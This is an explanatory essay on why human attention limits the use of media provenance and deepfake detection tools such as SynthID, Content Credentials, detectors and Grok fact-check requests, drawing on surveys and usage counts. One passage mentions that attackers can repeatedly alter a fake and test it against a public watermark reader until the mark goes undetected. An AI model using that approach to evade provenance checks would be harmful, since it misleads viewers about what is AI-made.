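# Human attention as the limit on provenance and fake detection

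## The tools for checking media and what they ask of a person

Media provenance and fake detection are ways of finding out where an image, video or recording came from, and whether AI made or altered it. Provenance tools rely on information that somebody added at the start, either a signed record attached to the file or a watermark hidden inside it. Detectors use only the content to estimate how likely it is that AI produced it. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok opened checking tools to the public in 2025 and 2026, and older aids such as reverse image search remain in use. All these tools need some human attention, because somebody has to start the check, or at least notice and understand the result.

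On 7 July 2026 an account on X posted a picture that appeared to show Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky, on life support. McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since, so the picture fitted existing speculation. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that it went viral on Reddit and X. The picture was fake, and its pixels carried a readable watermark from SynthID, a Google system that OpenAI had begun adding to its own images in May. The watermark survived the screenshots through which the picture spread, but people scrolling past could not see it, because it is invisible until somebody puts the file through a reader. The people known to have done that were fact-checkers. Snopes found the watermark, and so did Payne (2026), who used OpenAI's public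 checking page for *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*.

Any other viewer could have used the same page. It would have taken six steps:

1. Suspect the picture.
2. Save it, or take a screenshot.
3. Find and open a tool that reads this particular mark.
4. Upload the file.
5. Read the result.
6. Work out what the result means for the claim in the post.

Uploading is easy. Most of the difficulty is in steps 1, 3 and 6, and the tools differ mainly in how much of it they remove.

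### How each tool works, and how many steps it takes

An encoder adds an invisible watermark by changing the content too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later recovers the pattern. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "fragile" marks, which mild changes to the file destroy, from "robust" ones, which withstand certain kinds of alteration. SynthID, Google's robust watermark, usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression, according to the company's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. But EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that it missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, and cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.

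A positive result means that the company's AI made or edited at least part of the item, which could be a lightly retouched photograph or a wholly invented one. A negative result is much less informative, because the item may come from a generator that adds no watermark or one whose watermark the tool cannot read. Most watermarking systems are proprietary, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out how to remove the mark, so a viewer may have to try several tools. According to Google's help page, its Gemini chatbot recognises only content from Google's own AI. A viewer who checked the McConnell picture with Gemini would therefore have found no watermark, and might well have been reassured.

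The Gemini route also adds a step, because the viewer has to sign in, upload one file and then type a question such as "Is this AI-generated?", which makes seven steps in all. Users get roughly ten image checks in any 24 hours, which covers an occasional suspicion but is far too few for a feed. Google has since shortened the path in two ways. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces that SynthID Detector, a web page formerly limited to journalists and other early testers, is now open to everyone and reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Despite its name, it only reads watermarks and does not judge unmarked content. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, also describes a right-click check in the Chrome browser, which cuts the work to about four steps. The viewer must still become suspicious, then click, read the result and interpret it.

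Making watermark readers easy to access can also help attackers, who can alter a fake, test it, and alter it again until the reader no longer detects the watermark. Young and colleagues call for extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies open these tools to the public.

Signed provenance attaches a readable history to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes the open standard for these records, which are called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes statements about which tool made the item and when, what edits followed, which other images went into it, and whether AI was used. It adds a hash, a short value computed from the content that changes if the content changes, and signs the package with a cryptographic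 key. Software that later opens the file recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks the signer's certificate against a list of trusted ones.

If everything matches, the viewer knows only what signed the record and that nobody has tampered with the item since. A photographer can stage a scene, shoot it with a signing camera and get a valid record. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says that Content Credentials make no statement about factual accuracy and that C2PA "is not a deepfake detector". The software extracts the information that the maker or publisher attached and does not examine the picture for signs of AI. Even in a valid record, some statements deserve more trust than others. For example, a location may come from the camera's GPS or from somebody typing it in.

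The number of steps a viewer must take depends on whether the site displays credentials. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on images with valid credentials, so a viewer there has to notice the pin, click it, and read and interpret what it shows. Elsewhere, a viewer can install a browser extension that shows the pin, or take the file to a validator such as IPTC's Origin Verify. Using a validator takes the same six steps as before, but step 2 can fail because the record is in the file's metadata, which screenshots don't capture and many platforms strip out. IPTC notes that the copy LinkedIn displays has lost the record, so a person who saves a picture from LinkedIn cannot check it in a validator. Software can use a watermark or a fingerprint (a value computed from how the image looks, which stays similar after small changes) to find a copy of the record, if somebody stored one.

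Detectors need nothing from the maker of the item. Developers identify features that distinguish known AI output from camera footage, and the software scores new items on those features. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, released in the summer of 2026, scores each frame for statistical and frequency traces common in AI video, then combines the scores into an overall probability. In principle, detectors can catch fakes from generators that don't add watermarks. Nvidia intends its detector for broadcasters, news agencies and moderators, and offers the public only a demonstration version, which gave the EBU mixed results.

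A detector check also takes six steps, and the last one, interpreting the result, is the hardest step for any tool on this list. A watermark reader reports a mark or no mark, while a detector gives a score such as "70 per cent". How that score should affect the viewer's belief depends on how often the detector errs and how common fakes are among the items people check with it, and the viewer usually knows neither.

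Reverse image search is older than these tools and checks whether the same picture, or a similar one, has appeared on the web before. The search engine compares an uploaded image with those in its index and lists the matches. This works well on a real photograph with a false caption, because an earlier copy often turns up with the true date and place. Finding no match is weak evidence that a picture is real, because new fakes and new photographs both lack earlier copies. Five days after the life-support image appeared, McConnell's office released a genuine picture of the senator, and some users insisted that it dated from 2023. Payne (2026), in *Mitch McConnell Photo Released In July 2026 Has NOT Been Publicly Available*, ran a reverse image search, found no earlier publication, and also pointed to a newspaper dated 12 July on McConnell's lap. Other users said that AI had made the picture,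 which the lack of matches could not disprove. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, consulted several digital forensics experts, who found no evidence of AI generation.

A reverse image search takes about seven or eight steps. The viewer saves and uploads the image, then spends longer going through the matches, opening the earliest and comparing its caption with the claim. Google now places an AI-written summary above some image results, but relying on it instead of reading the matches can mislead the viewer. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that several of these summaries repeated false captions the British fact-checking charity had already debunked.

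Asking a chatbot "is this real?" takes the least work of all. A user on X who suspects a picture can ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, without saving or uploading anything, then read the answer and decide whether to believe it. But it is hard to tell whether an answer comes from a watermark reader or only from how the picture looks, because both are written in the same confident prose. Mind Matters, a news and analysis site, quotes the journalist Novak, who finds that Grok often gets such questions wrong. Even a chatbot that uses a watermark reader can misreport the result. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini repeatedly about one image that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that Google's AI tools had manipulated the image, but by the third test it answered that the image was not made with Google's AI. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*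 (Schenk, 2026) reports the same sort of contradiction for a single video file. A careful person would therefore ask again in a new chat, which adds back much of the work the chatbot saved.

### Attention as the scarce resource

Four or seven steps is little work for one picture but a lot for every picture in a feed. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the general point in a 1971 essay on organisations, which Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden falls on the recipient. Simon used to suggest that friends work out what their newspaper cost them with reading time included, and the result alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel.

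Simon drew from this a rule for designers that a new information system reduces the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it produces. In a passage that *Information and Attention* quotes, he says the crucial question is how much information the system will allow to be withheld from other people's attention. He thought designers usually worked backwards by starting with what a system would supply. A checking page does badly by Simon's rule because it leaves the feed as full as it was and gives the viewer one more result to read. Checking may still be worth the effort for a picture that matters, as the newspaper was for Simon's friends, but the viewer has to decide which pictures matter before knowing anything about them.

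The people who design Content Credentials have thought about this. The user-experience guidance from C2PA recommends showing a record in four levels:

- Level 1 is a small icon, or a short piece of text, which indicates that credentials are present and whether they are valid.
- Level 2 is a compact summary, with the signer, a trusted timestamp if there is one, and how the item began.
- Level 3 is the full record, including the editing history and the other files that went into the item.
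- Level 4 is a forensic tool, usually separate from the site where the item appeared, for journalists, forensic experts and lawyers who need every technical detail.

The stated reason for the layers is that they respect "user attention" while keeping the detail available to anyone who wants it. Simon would probably have approved of keeping most of the record out of sight. But the choice of what to hide is awkward in the basic version of this design, where the icon shows only that a valid record exists. An AI image and a news photograph can carry the same icon if both have valid credentials, and the viewer has to click through to level 2 to tell them apart. The guidance lets designers move a notice about AI up to level 1, and mentions laws that may require one. It also lets them hide the icon on phones until the viewer taps the picture, so that even level 1 takes a tap to see.

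### On-request checks and automatic display

An on-request check happens only if the viewer starts it, for example by uploading a picture to OpenAI's page, running a reverse image search, or asking Grok. Automatic display shows a result to viewers who have not asked for one. TikTok, for instance, automatically labels a post when the file arrives with a C2PA record of AI generation. A viewer who does nothing gets a result only with automatic display, and may still not notice the label.

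A single product can show some facts automatically and others only on request. LinkedIn displays its pin automatically, but viewers have to click to see the signer's name. It therefore makes more sense to ask which facts reach a passive viewer than to classify whole tools as automatic or on-request. Few facts do at present, and IPTC says that credentials are not shown to users by default. Young and colleagues want platforms to validate and display C2PA records routinely, and call for research into tools that show provenance where people already are.

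People can easily mistake a tool's accuracy or availability for its use. Accuracy is how often the tool is right about the items it is given. A tool can wrongly flag an item as AI-made or wrongly clear it. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID checker reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Availability is whether a given person can reach a tool that covers the item. OpenAI's page did not accept video as of late summer 2026, so journalists were uploading screenshots of suspicious clips instead. Use is whether anyone ran the tool on the item, and whether they did so before or after they believed it.

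Announcements mostly concern the first two. When Google brought image checks to the Gemini app in late 2025, its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported over 20 billion watermarked items, but that figure doesn't show how many of them anyone checked. The Next Web called the McConnell case SynthID's first major real-world win. That is fair as a verdict on the watermark, which lasted long enough for the readers to find it, but the picture had gone viral by then. Professionals seem to be the regular users, while ordinary viewers, on the evidence so far, rarely check anything. Snopes tells its newsletter readers that SynthID turns up in practically all of its stories debunking fake images because it is convenient, and advises against relying on it alone.

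## How often people run a check

In four recent surveys of American or British adults, 39 to 82 per cent said they check what they see online, depending largely on how the pollster worded the question. Records of tool use suggest that checking is much less common. According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), Google handles more than a million watermark checks a day across Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. Those products have billions of users. Some of the gap comes from people exaggerating how much they check, but probably more of it arises because the surveys count people who ever check, while Google counts individual checks.

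### Surveys of checking habits

CNET, a technology news site, asked US adults who use social media how they work out whether an image or video is legitimate. Seventy-two per cent do something, as O'Rourke reports in *Can You Identify AI Content?* (2026), and many of them named more than one method:

- looking for visual cues, such as misplaced shadows, distorted hands or an odd background (60 per cent)
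- looking for a label that marks the item as AI-generated (30 per cent)
- searching for the image or video elsewhere online (25 per cent)
- using a deepfake detection tool (5 per cent)

Another 25 per cent do nothing, and the share is higher among Generation X (29 per cent) and Boomers (36 per cent). PhoneArena's *44% say they can spot AI fakes. Can you?*, which covers the same survey, adds that 3 per cent assume the item is fake.

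Only searching elsewhere and using a detector are on-request checks. Between 25 and 30 per cent of respondents do at least one of them, depending on how far the two groups overlap, so excluding people who only look cuts the headline figure of 72 per cent by more than half. Looking takes almost no effort, which is presumably why it is so popular, but it is a poor substitute for a check. PhoneArena notes that counting fingers no longer exposes an AI image. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), cites research in which people correctly identified high-quality deepfake videos only about a quarter of the time. Looking for a label can work better, but only if the content has been labelled.

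The CNET percentages also don't show how often people check. Someone who ran one reverse image search two years ago and someone who runs three a day could both be among the 25 per cent who say they search elsewhere.

An older survey, *A Global Study on Image Information Literacy* (2023), asked 10,007 adults in the US and UK how often they verify images. The Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, conducted it with the polling company Morning Consult and support from Google. Thirty-nine per cent said they always or regularly try to verify images they find online, and 44 per cent said the same of images they plan to share. About 87 per cent try at least occasionally. Among these people, the most common methods were looking for visual discrepancies (45 per cent) and using a search engine to find out more (44 per cent). Thirty-two per cent said they always or regularly use reverse image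 search.

That last figure is hard to believe. It implies that about 28 per cent of all the adults surveyed regularly do something that takes seven or eight steps. Only 34 per cent of those who verify images said they check whether an image appears on other websites, which is the main purpose of a reverse image search. So either nearly everyone who makes that check does so regularly, or many respondents chose the answer that made them look better. Among those who verify images, 43 per cent of Millennials claimed to run reverse searches regularly, against 16 per cent of Boomers.

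Surveys about news in general find even higher figures. *What does it mean to 'do your own research'* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,560 US adults from December 2025. Eighty-two per cent said that they "do their own research" at least sometimes to find out whether a news story is accurate, and 37 per cent said that they do so extremely or very often. Respondents understood the phrase broadly. For 84 per cent it included comparing different sources, and for 72 per cent it included using a search engine. But 70 per cent also included questioning what major news organisations report, which a person can do without looking anything up, and 63 per cent included looking for personal stories. A respondent could easily be among the 82 per cent without ever having run a tool on a picture.

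ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality* deals more directly with what people do when they are in doubt. ZINE, an online publication, had YouGov ask over a thousand Americans how they respond when they can't tell whether AI made something. Fifty-two per cent said they search to verify it, 23 per cent ignore it and move on, 12 per cent assume it is fake and 2 per cent assume it is real. ZINE thinks the 52 per cent is inflated, because checking takes so much effort, and cites an earlier case in which validating one odd statistic took hours. This argument is weak, since a respondent may well count a twenty-second search as verifying. Google's usage figures, discussed below, are a better reason to doubt the 52 per cent.

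*How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* draws on a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The survey asked people in many countries where they would usually go if they decided to check something important that they suspected was false, but it did not ask how often they check. Trusted news outlets were the most common answer, with official sources and search engines also near the top, and 13 per cent didn't know. People under 35 were much more likely than older people to name chatbots, social media or other users' comments. Among the one in five respondents who could not place themselves politically, 29 per cent didn't know where they would go.

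Many respondents also named fact-checking websites, although these sites generally have very small regular audiences. The institute concludes that fact-checkers play an important role in moments of doubt. People may also name them because they sound like the right answer, and naming a site in a survey is much easier than finding the right page on it at the right moment. The institute cites web-tracking work by Guess and colleagues (2020) on the known difficulty of getting a particular fact-check to the people who saw the false claim.

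### Counts of watermark checks

Google began letting people check images in the Gemini app on 20 November 2025. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing Google, that people had run 50 million checks by 19 May 2026. That day, Pichai announced that SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos and that the Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users. That is about one check for every 2,000 watermarked items, or one for every 18 monthly users over six months. Pichai said only that "millions of people" were using the detector, so the great majority of Gemini users had probably never tried it.

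One check per 2,000 items is a rough guide at best. The easiest problem to fix is that the two counts cover different periods, since Google has been watermarking since 2023 and the checks in Gemini started more than two years later. Google gave a total of over 20 billion watermarked items on the day the checks began, and Constantin gives over 180 billion images and videos for early October 2026. It is therefore possible to compare the checks in each period with the items that Google added in the same period:

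| Period | Checks per day | New watermarked items per day | New items per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 to 19 May 2026 | about 280,000 | about 440 million | about 1,600 |
| 19 May to early October 2026 | about 1 million | about 570 million | about 570 |

These figures are approximate because Google rounds its totals and reports them as minimums. By these figures, checking became roughly three times as common relative to new watermarked material, but the rows aren't fully comparable. The earlier row is a six-month average for the Gemini app alone, while the later row also includes Search and Chrome and uses the daily rate Google reported at the end of the period. Some of the growth may come from the shorter process in Chrome, where a check takes about four steps instead of seven, and some may come from Google offering the feature in more places. The published totals don't separate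 the two.

All three products check only on request, according to Google DeepMind. The ratio still isn't the checking rate, the share of encounters in which a viewer runs a check, and could be higher or lower than it. Many AI images never leave the chat where they were made, so nobody else can check them, which lowers the ratio relative to the checking rate. But thousands of people may see a posted image, and each view is a separate opportunity to check it, which raises the ratio relative to the checking rate.

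The number of checks per view depends on how many views each posted item gets, as two invented cases show. Suppose people post one in every hundred watermarked items, and each posted item gets 1,000 views. There are then ten views for every item made, so one check per 2,000 items is one check per 20,000 views. If each posted item gets only 50 views, there is half a view for every item made, so the same rate is one check per 1,000 views.

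The count of checks also has problems. Many people may check the same item, as they probably did with the McConnell picture, and a user who distrusts Gemini's first answer may check one file several times. A person who uploads a genuine photograph adds to the count of checks but not to the count of watermarked items. Others will have tested the tool with a picture they made themselves.

Dividing the number of checks by the number of people avoids most of these difficulties. Pichai says the AI summaries in Google Search have over 2.5 billion monthly users, so at least that many people use Search. A million checks a day among 2.5 billion people averages one check per person about every seven years. Many of those people have surely never heard of the feature, and some use other companies' tools. But even if the number of checks were ten times as high, the average would be fewer than two per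 person a year.

CNET's survey figure of 5 per cent for the use of detection tools fits these numbers fairly well. It amounts to roughly ten million Americans. If they alone had made the million daily checks that Google counts worldwide, each would have run one about every ten days. Many of those checks must come from other countries, so most of the ten million probably run checks only occasionally, unless they mainly use other companies' tools.

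ZINE's 52 per cent is harder to reconcile with the records. About a third of ZINE's respondents said they come across doubtful material every day. If half of that third searched once a day, Americans would make more than 40 million verification searches daily, compared with Google's one million watermark checks worldwide. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people can also verify a picture by typing a few words about it into a search engine, which Google's watermark count doesn't include. But very few of the searches people report can involve a watermark reader.

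### Fact-check requests on X

Asking a chatbot in a public thread is the easiest way to run a check, and it leaves a record that researchers can collect. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and to the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. That is about 7,000 a day, mostly about politics, economics and current events. These requests made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of some 22 million, so even people already talking to a chatbot usually wanted something other than a fact-check.

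The daily number may have grown since. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a fact-check every day, but that figure may include other languages, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier one to get a growth rate. Indicator, where Mantzarlis writes, has built a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests, on the theory that many people asking "is this true?" is a good sign of viral misinformation, whatever Grok answers.

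In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) took a random sample of 169,137 requests to the chatbot, in all languages and with its replies, from 7 March 2025, when X integrated Grok, to 28 May. A language model sorted the requests by purpose. Verification made up 17.8 per cent, second to general requests for information (36.6 per cent) and ahead of debate (12.5 per cent) and humour (9.9 per cent).

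That 17.8 per cent is more than twice the share Renault and colleagues found. The two teams covered different months, languages and bots, and any sorting by purpose depends on how the categories are defined. Bobek and colleagues' model agreed with two human assistants fairly well but far from perfectly, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.767 (0.5 is chance). Probably between one request in thirteen and one in six is an attempt to verify something. Not all of these are checks on media, because "is this true?" may refer to a statistic or a quotation rather than a photograph.

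Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8 per cent of users asked Grok only once, and call its adoption "widespread but shallow". That percentage is probably too high, because they counted only the requests in a sample. The totals in Renault and colleagues' study imply that users had several million English interactions with the bots in those months. Bobek and colleagues' sample holds about 83,000 English requests, so it probably includes no more than a few per cent of the total. At a sampling rate of 2 per cent, most users who had asked ten times would be missing from the data, and about nine in ten of those who did appear would appear only once. The sample also ends less than three months after Grok's introduction, so people who discovered it in late May had hardly any time to ask again. Many users may have tried Grok once and lost interest, but this evidence doesn't establish that.

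The figures on timing are more solid. Half of the verification requests came more than six hours after the post, later than any other kind of request, while jokes and casual chat came within minutes. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, so almost all of the delay occurs before somebody asks, and by then many people have already seen the post.

Few people see Grok's answers. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so asking Grok is closer to a private check than its public setting suggests. People still tend to ask Grok before a correction appears through Community Notes, the platform's own system, in which volunteers write notes and rate one another's. Of the Grok-targeted posts that eventually received a note rated helpful, 85.7 per cent had drawn a Grok request before the note became visible. But only 4.9 per cent of the posts that people asked Grok about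 received a note, whether or not it was rated helpful.

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse held for Perplexity. Both bots work on X, so the political mix of its users can't explain both results. Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which agrees with earlier studies of professional fact-checkers and crowd judgments.

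Grok's fact-checking users lean Republican, which would have been hard to predict from the surveys. Eddy and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in how often people research a news story. ZINE reports that 63 per cent of liberals search to verify doubtful content, against 42 per cent of conservatives.

The answers users get are informative but unreliable. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their agreement did not differ significantly from the human level. The two bots gave matching evaluations for 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated, and in 13.6 per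 cent of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Mantzarlis thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong over many requests, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story, having seen it spread false information about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran.

In an experiment with 1,592 US participants, Renault and colleagues found that reading these fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. A check can therefore help the person who reads it even when it comes from an imperfect chatbot. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

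### Why surveys give higher figures

Surveys and usage records would give different results even if everyone told the truth, because surveys measure the share of people who check and usage records measure the share of encounters that lead to a check. Suppose 100 adults each see 200 images and videos a day. Twenty-five of them run one reverse image search a week, and the rest never do. A survey answered honestly would find that 25 per cent search for images elsewhere online, the same as CNET's figure. In a week, however, the group sees 140,000 items and checks 25 of them, or one in 5,600. The gap between the two measures grows as people see more media.

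Many surveys also ask only about items that people already doubt. The Reuters Institute asked about information that respondents suspected was false, and ZINE asked about content they were unsure of. Suppose one of the imaginary adults doubts five items a week and looks up half of them. That person can truthfully claim to verify doubtful content about half the time, while checking fewer than two in every thousand items. ZINE also points out that such surveys capture only the moments when people notice their own suspicion. The answers therefore leave out fakes convincing enough to raise no doubt, which are the ones that most need checking.

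The Reuters Institute warns that many of us may also overestimate how often and how thoroughly we check. Respondents know which answer is the responsible one, so saying that they scroll past without checking means admitting a small failure. Ninety-four per cent of Eddy and colleagues' respondents thought it at least somewhat important for people to do their own research on the news, and 73 per cent of Poynter's said it was extremely or very important to be able to verify images. Memory probably adds to the overestimate, because people are more likely to remember the one picture they looked up than the hundreds they didn't.

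ZINE also suggests that the pressure differs between groups, with liberals wanting to seem diligent and younger people wanting to seem fluent with technology. That may be right, but ZINE infers it from the same survey answers, which can't show whether a group exaggerates more or checks more.

Usage records have the opposite fault, because they miss a good deal of checking. Google's figure of a million a day leaves out OpenAI's page, ordinary reverse image searches and everything people ask Grok. It also leaves out checks made without a special tool, such as reading the comments or asking a friend. In Poynter's survey, 20 per cent of the people who verify images said they show a picture to others for an opinion. The true rate of checking in the broadest sense must lie between the surveys and the records. The records are a much better guide to how often people read a watermark or run a detector,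 because even survey respondents rarely claim to use such tools.

### What a true checking rate would need

Measuring the checking rate directly would require counting both the content people see and the checks they run, and few organisations have both counts. Google knows when somebody uploads a screenshot to Gemini, but usually not how many other pictures that person scrolled past first. A social media platform knows what appeared on the screen, but can't see a check the viewer later runs in another app.

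Grok on X is an exception because the posts, their view counts and the requests to verify them are all on one platform. A researcher could draw a random sample of posts containing images or video, including posts that nobody questioned, and divide the number of verification requests by the number of views. Bobek and colleagues started from posts that had attracted at least one Grok request, which suited their comparison with Community Notes but would make a checking rate far too high. Even a random sample would miss people who checked a picture with another tool, such as Google.

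Alternatively, volunteers could let researchers install software that records what they see and which tools they open. This would record checks in any app, and the study wouldn't have to be enormous. At the hypothetical rate of one check per 5,600 items, 1,000 people who each saw 1,400 items a week would make about 250 checks in one week. If the true rate were one in 100,000, they would make only 14, and the study would need to run for months. People who know that software is watching them may also check more than usual, so the measured rate would probably be somewhat high.

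The researchers would still have to decide what counts as an encounter. Viewers have little chance to doubt a picture they see for half a second, and counting every such glimpse would push the rate towards zero. A low rate over all media also needn't be worrying, because nobody has much reason to check a cousin's holiday photographs. A more useful denominator would be the images and videos that people believe and act on, or share. Sharing is easier to observe because it leaves a timestamped record, and researchers could see whether the check came before or after the share. Only slightly more of Poynter's respondents said they regularly verify images they plan to share (44 per cent) than images they merely find (39 per cent).

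## What prompts a person to check

Checking a picture takes a minute or two. The effort pays off only if the picture is fake and believing it would have done some harm. A viewer who weighed this up would check when:

suspicion × stakes × trust in the tool > cost

A viewer who would otherwise believe an item will check it only if the expected value of knowing whether it is fake exceeds the time and effort of the check. That expected value is the product of suspicion, stakes and trust. Suspicion is the viewer's estimate of the probability that the item is fake, the stakes are what the viewer would lose by believing a fake, and trust is the viewer's estimate of the chance that the tool would expose one. A viewer who has already dismissed the item would check only to avoid rejecting something real.

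### Three cases

The figures in this table are invented. Every check costs 50 cents (two minutes at $15 an hour), and trust is 80 per cent.

| Item | Suspicion | Stakes | Expected value of a check | Suspicion needed to justify a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A funny animal clip | 30% | $0.10 | 2 cents | no level is enough |
| A political video the viewer agrees with | 2% | $5 | 8 cents | 12.5% |
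| A voice message from a relative asking for $2,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $32 | about 0.03% |

The viewer of the animal clip is right not to check it, even if they strongly suspect it is fake, because the clip is about as funny either way. The political video is more troubling because the $5 is mostly the embarrassment of being caught sharing a fake, and it leaves out any harm to other people when false beliefs about a candidate spread. A viewer can therefore be sensible, for their own purposes, not to check something that the public would want checked. An opponent of the video's message, with a 20 per cent suspicion that it is fake, would get 80 cents of value from the same check and would run it.

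The relative's message is worth checking even if the suspected chance that it is fake is only one in 3,200, and calling the relative's usual number is a better check than any detector. Yet some people send the money without calling. The inequality can partly explain this, since delay could do harm if the relative really is in trouble. But the more natural explanation is that it never occurred to them that the message might be fake, so they never weighed whether to check.

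### A test with a one-click check

*The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment that is a good test of the inequality because it recorded actual decisions to check. The researchers showed 662 Americans 18 news items from the fact-checking site Snopes, each with a headline, a short text and an image, and asked whether each was true. Half of the participants also had a "Verify the news" button, which they could use on up to nine items to see the correct answer. Some participants in each half earned an extra $0.20 for each correct judgment.

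Participants with the button and no bonus checked 40 per cent of the items, or about seven of the nine they were allowed. Usage records suggest that people check far less with real tools. The inequality predicts a high rate when a check takes one click and is always right, but the participants also had nothing else to do, and the researchers had just asked them whether the news was true. Average accuracy was 54 per cent without the button and 72 per cent with it, and checking a particular item raised the chance of judging it correctly by about 40 percentage points.

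The stakes term predicted checking poorly. When a correct answer pays $0.20, a participant who would otherwise be right 54 per cent of the time gains about 9 cents, on average, by clicking the button. People offered this bonus checked 39 per cent of items, no more than those without it. A later version paid $1, which makes a click worth about 46 cents, but checking didn't rise significantly. People were limited to nine checks and left about two unused on average. The limit may have hidden a small effect, but it doesn't explain the unused checks. People also didn't check more when an item touched on their personal interests.

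Participants also checked slightly more often when they thought an item was important to society or planned to discuss it with family or friends. Checking rose by three or four percentage points for each extra point on the rating scale. Wanting to repost an item had no significant effect.

Suspicion, or at least uncertainty, had a larger effect. Each extra point on the scale of how easy an item seemed to judge reduced checking by ten percentage points, and having heard of the item before reduced it by 22 points. Bodishtianu and colleagues take this as support for the theory of limited attention, in which people save their effort for items they can't judge on their own. The finding also fits the inequality, because a person who feels sure of the answer expects to learn little from checking.

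Trust in the tool is harder to isolate. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) found that aids against misinformation stopped helping people once the aids made errors. People who have seen a tool fail presumably also have less reason to use it again.

### Belief as the default

Levine, a communication researcher, thinks that people usually accept what others communicate, without estimating the probability that it is false, until a "trigger" makes them consider deception. He summarises this truth-default theory in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021). A trigger may be an apparent motive to lie, odd behaviour, a conflict with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Without one, the viewer of the political video does not assign it a 2 per cent chance of being fake, because the viewer hasn't considered whether it is fake. Higher stakes would then make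 a difference only if they also prompted the viewer to consider this.

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first attributed people's bias towards belief to lazy or flawed thinking. He later decided that the bias was useful, since most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it. The drawback is that people occasionally believe a liar.

His favourite evidence comes from research assistants who pose as ordinary participants in experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, so they detect this deception with close to zero accuracy. Accuracy is about 54 per cent in ordinary lie-detection experiments, but there the researcher triggers suspicion by asking people to look for lies.

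Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested whether a good fake is enough by itself to make people suspicious. They recruited 1,093 people in the UK and showed each five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips, while another saw four genuine clips and a deepfake by a visual-effects artist. Neither of these groups received a warning. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1 per cent of the first group said yes, compared with 32.9 per cent of the group that had seen the deepfake.

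The deepfake raised no more suspicion than real footage did. It was a single high-quality video, and viewers would probably have noticed a crude one. A third of the people who saw only genuine clips found something odd in them. If people checked whenever something looked odd, many of their checks would be on real videos.

A warning supplies the missing trigger, but it doesn't tell people where to look. Lewis and colleagues told a third group that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent picked only the deepfake, and nearly half picked more than one video. Levine reports a similar pattern for lies in general. Suspicious people catch more lies but also doubt more honest statements, and the two effects roughly cancel out. He thinks people need to be suspicious selectively and to examine the content in context. In *Automated Trust* (2026), he applies the theory to AI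 and calls fact-checking the gold standard for establishing accuracy, but people won't think to do it without a trigger.

Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, point to a rival explanation, the adaptive-lie-detector theory. In this theory, people without useful clues make an educated guess of "true" because most communication is honest. A person who is guessing is still slightly suspicious, so high stakes alone could justify a check, whereas a person in Levine's default state would not consider one. Sending $2,000 to an impostor without calling back fits Levine's theory better, although panic could produce the same behaviour.

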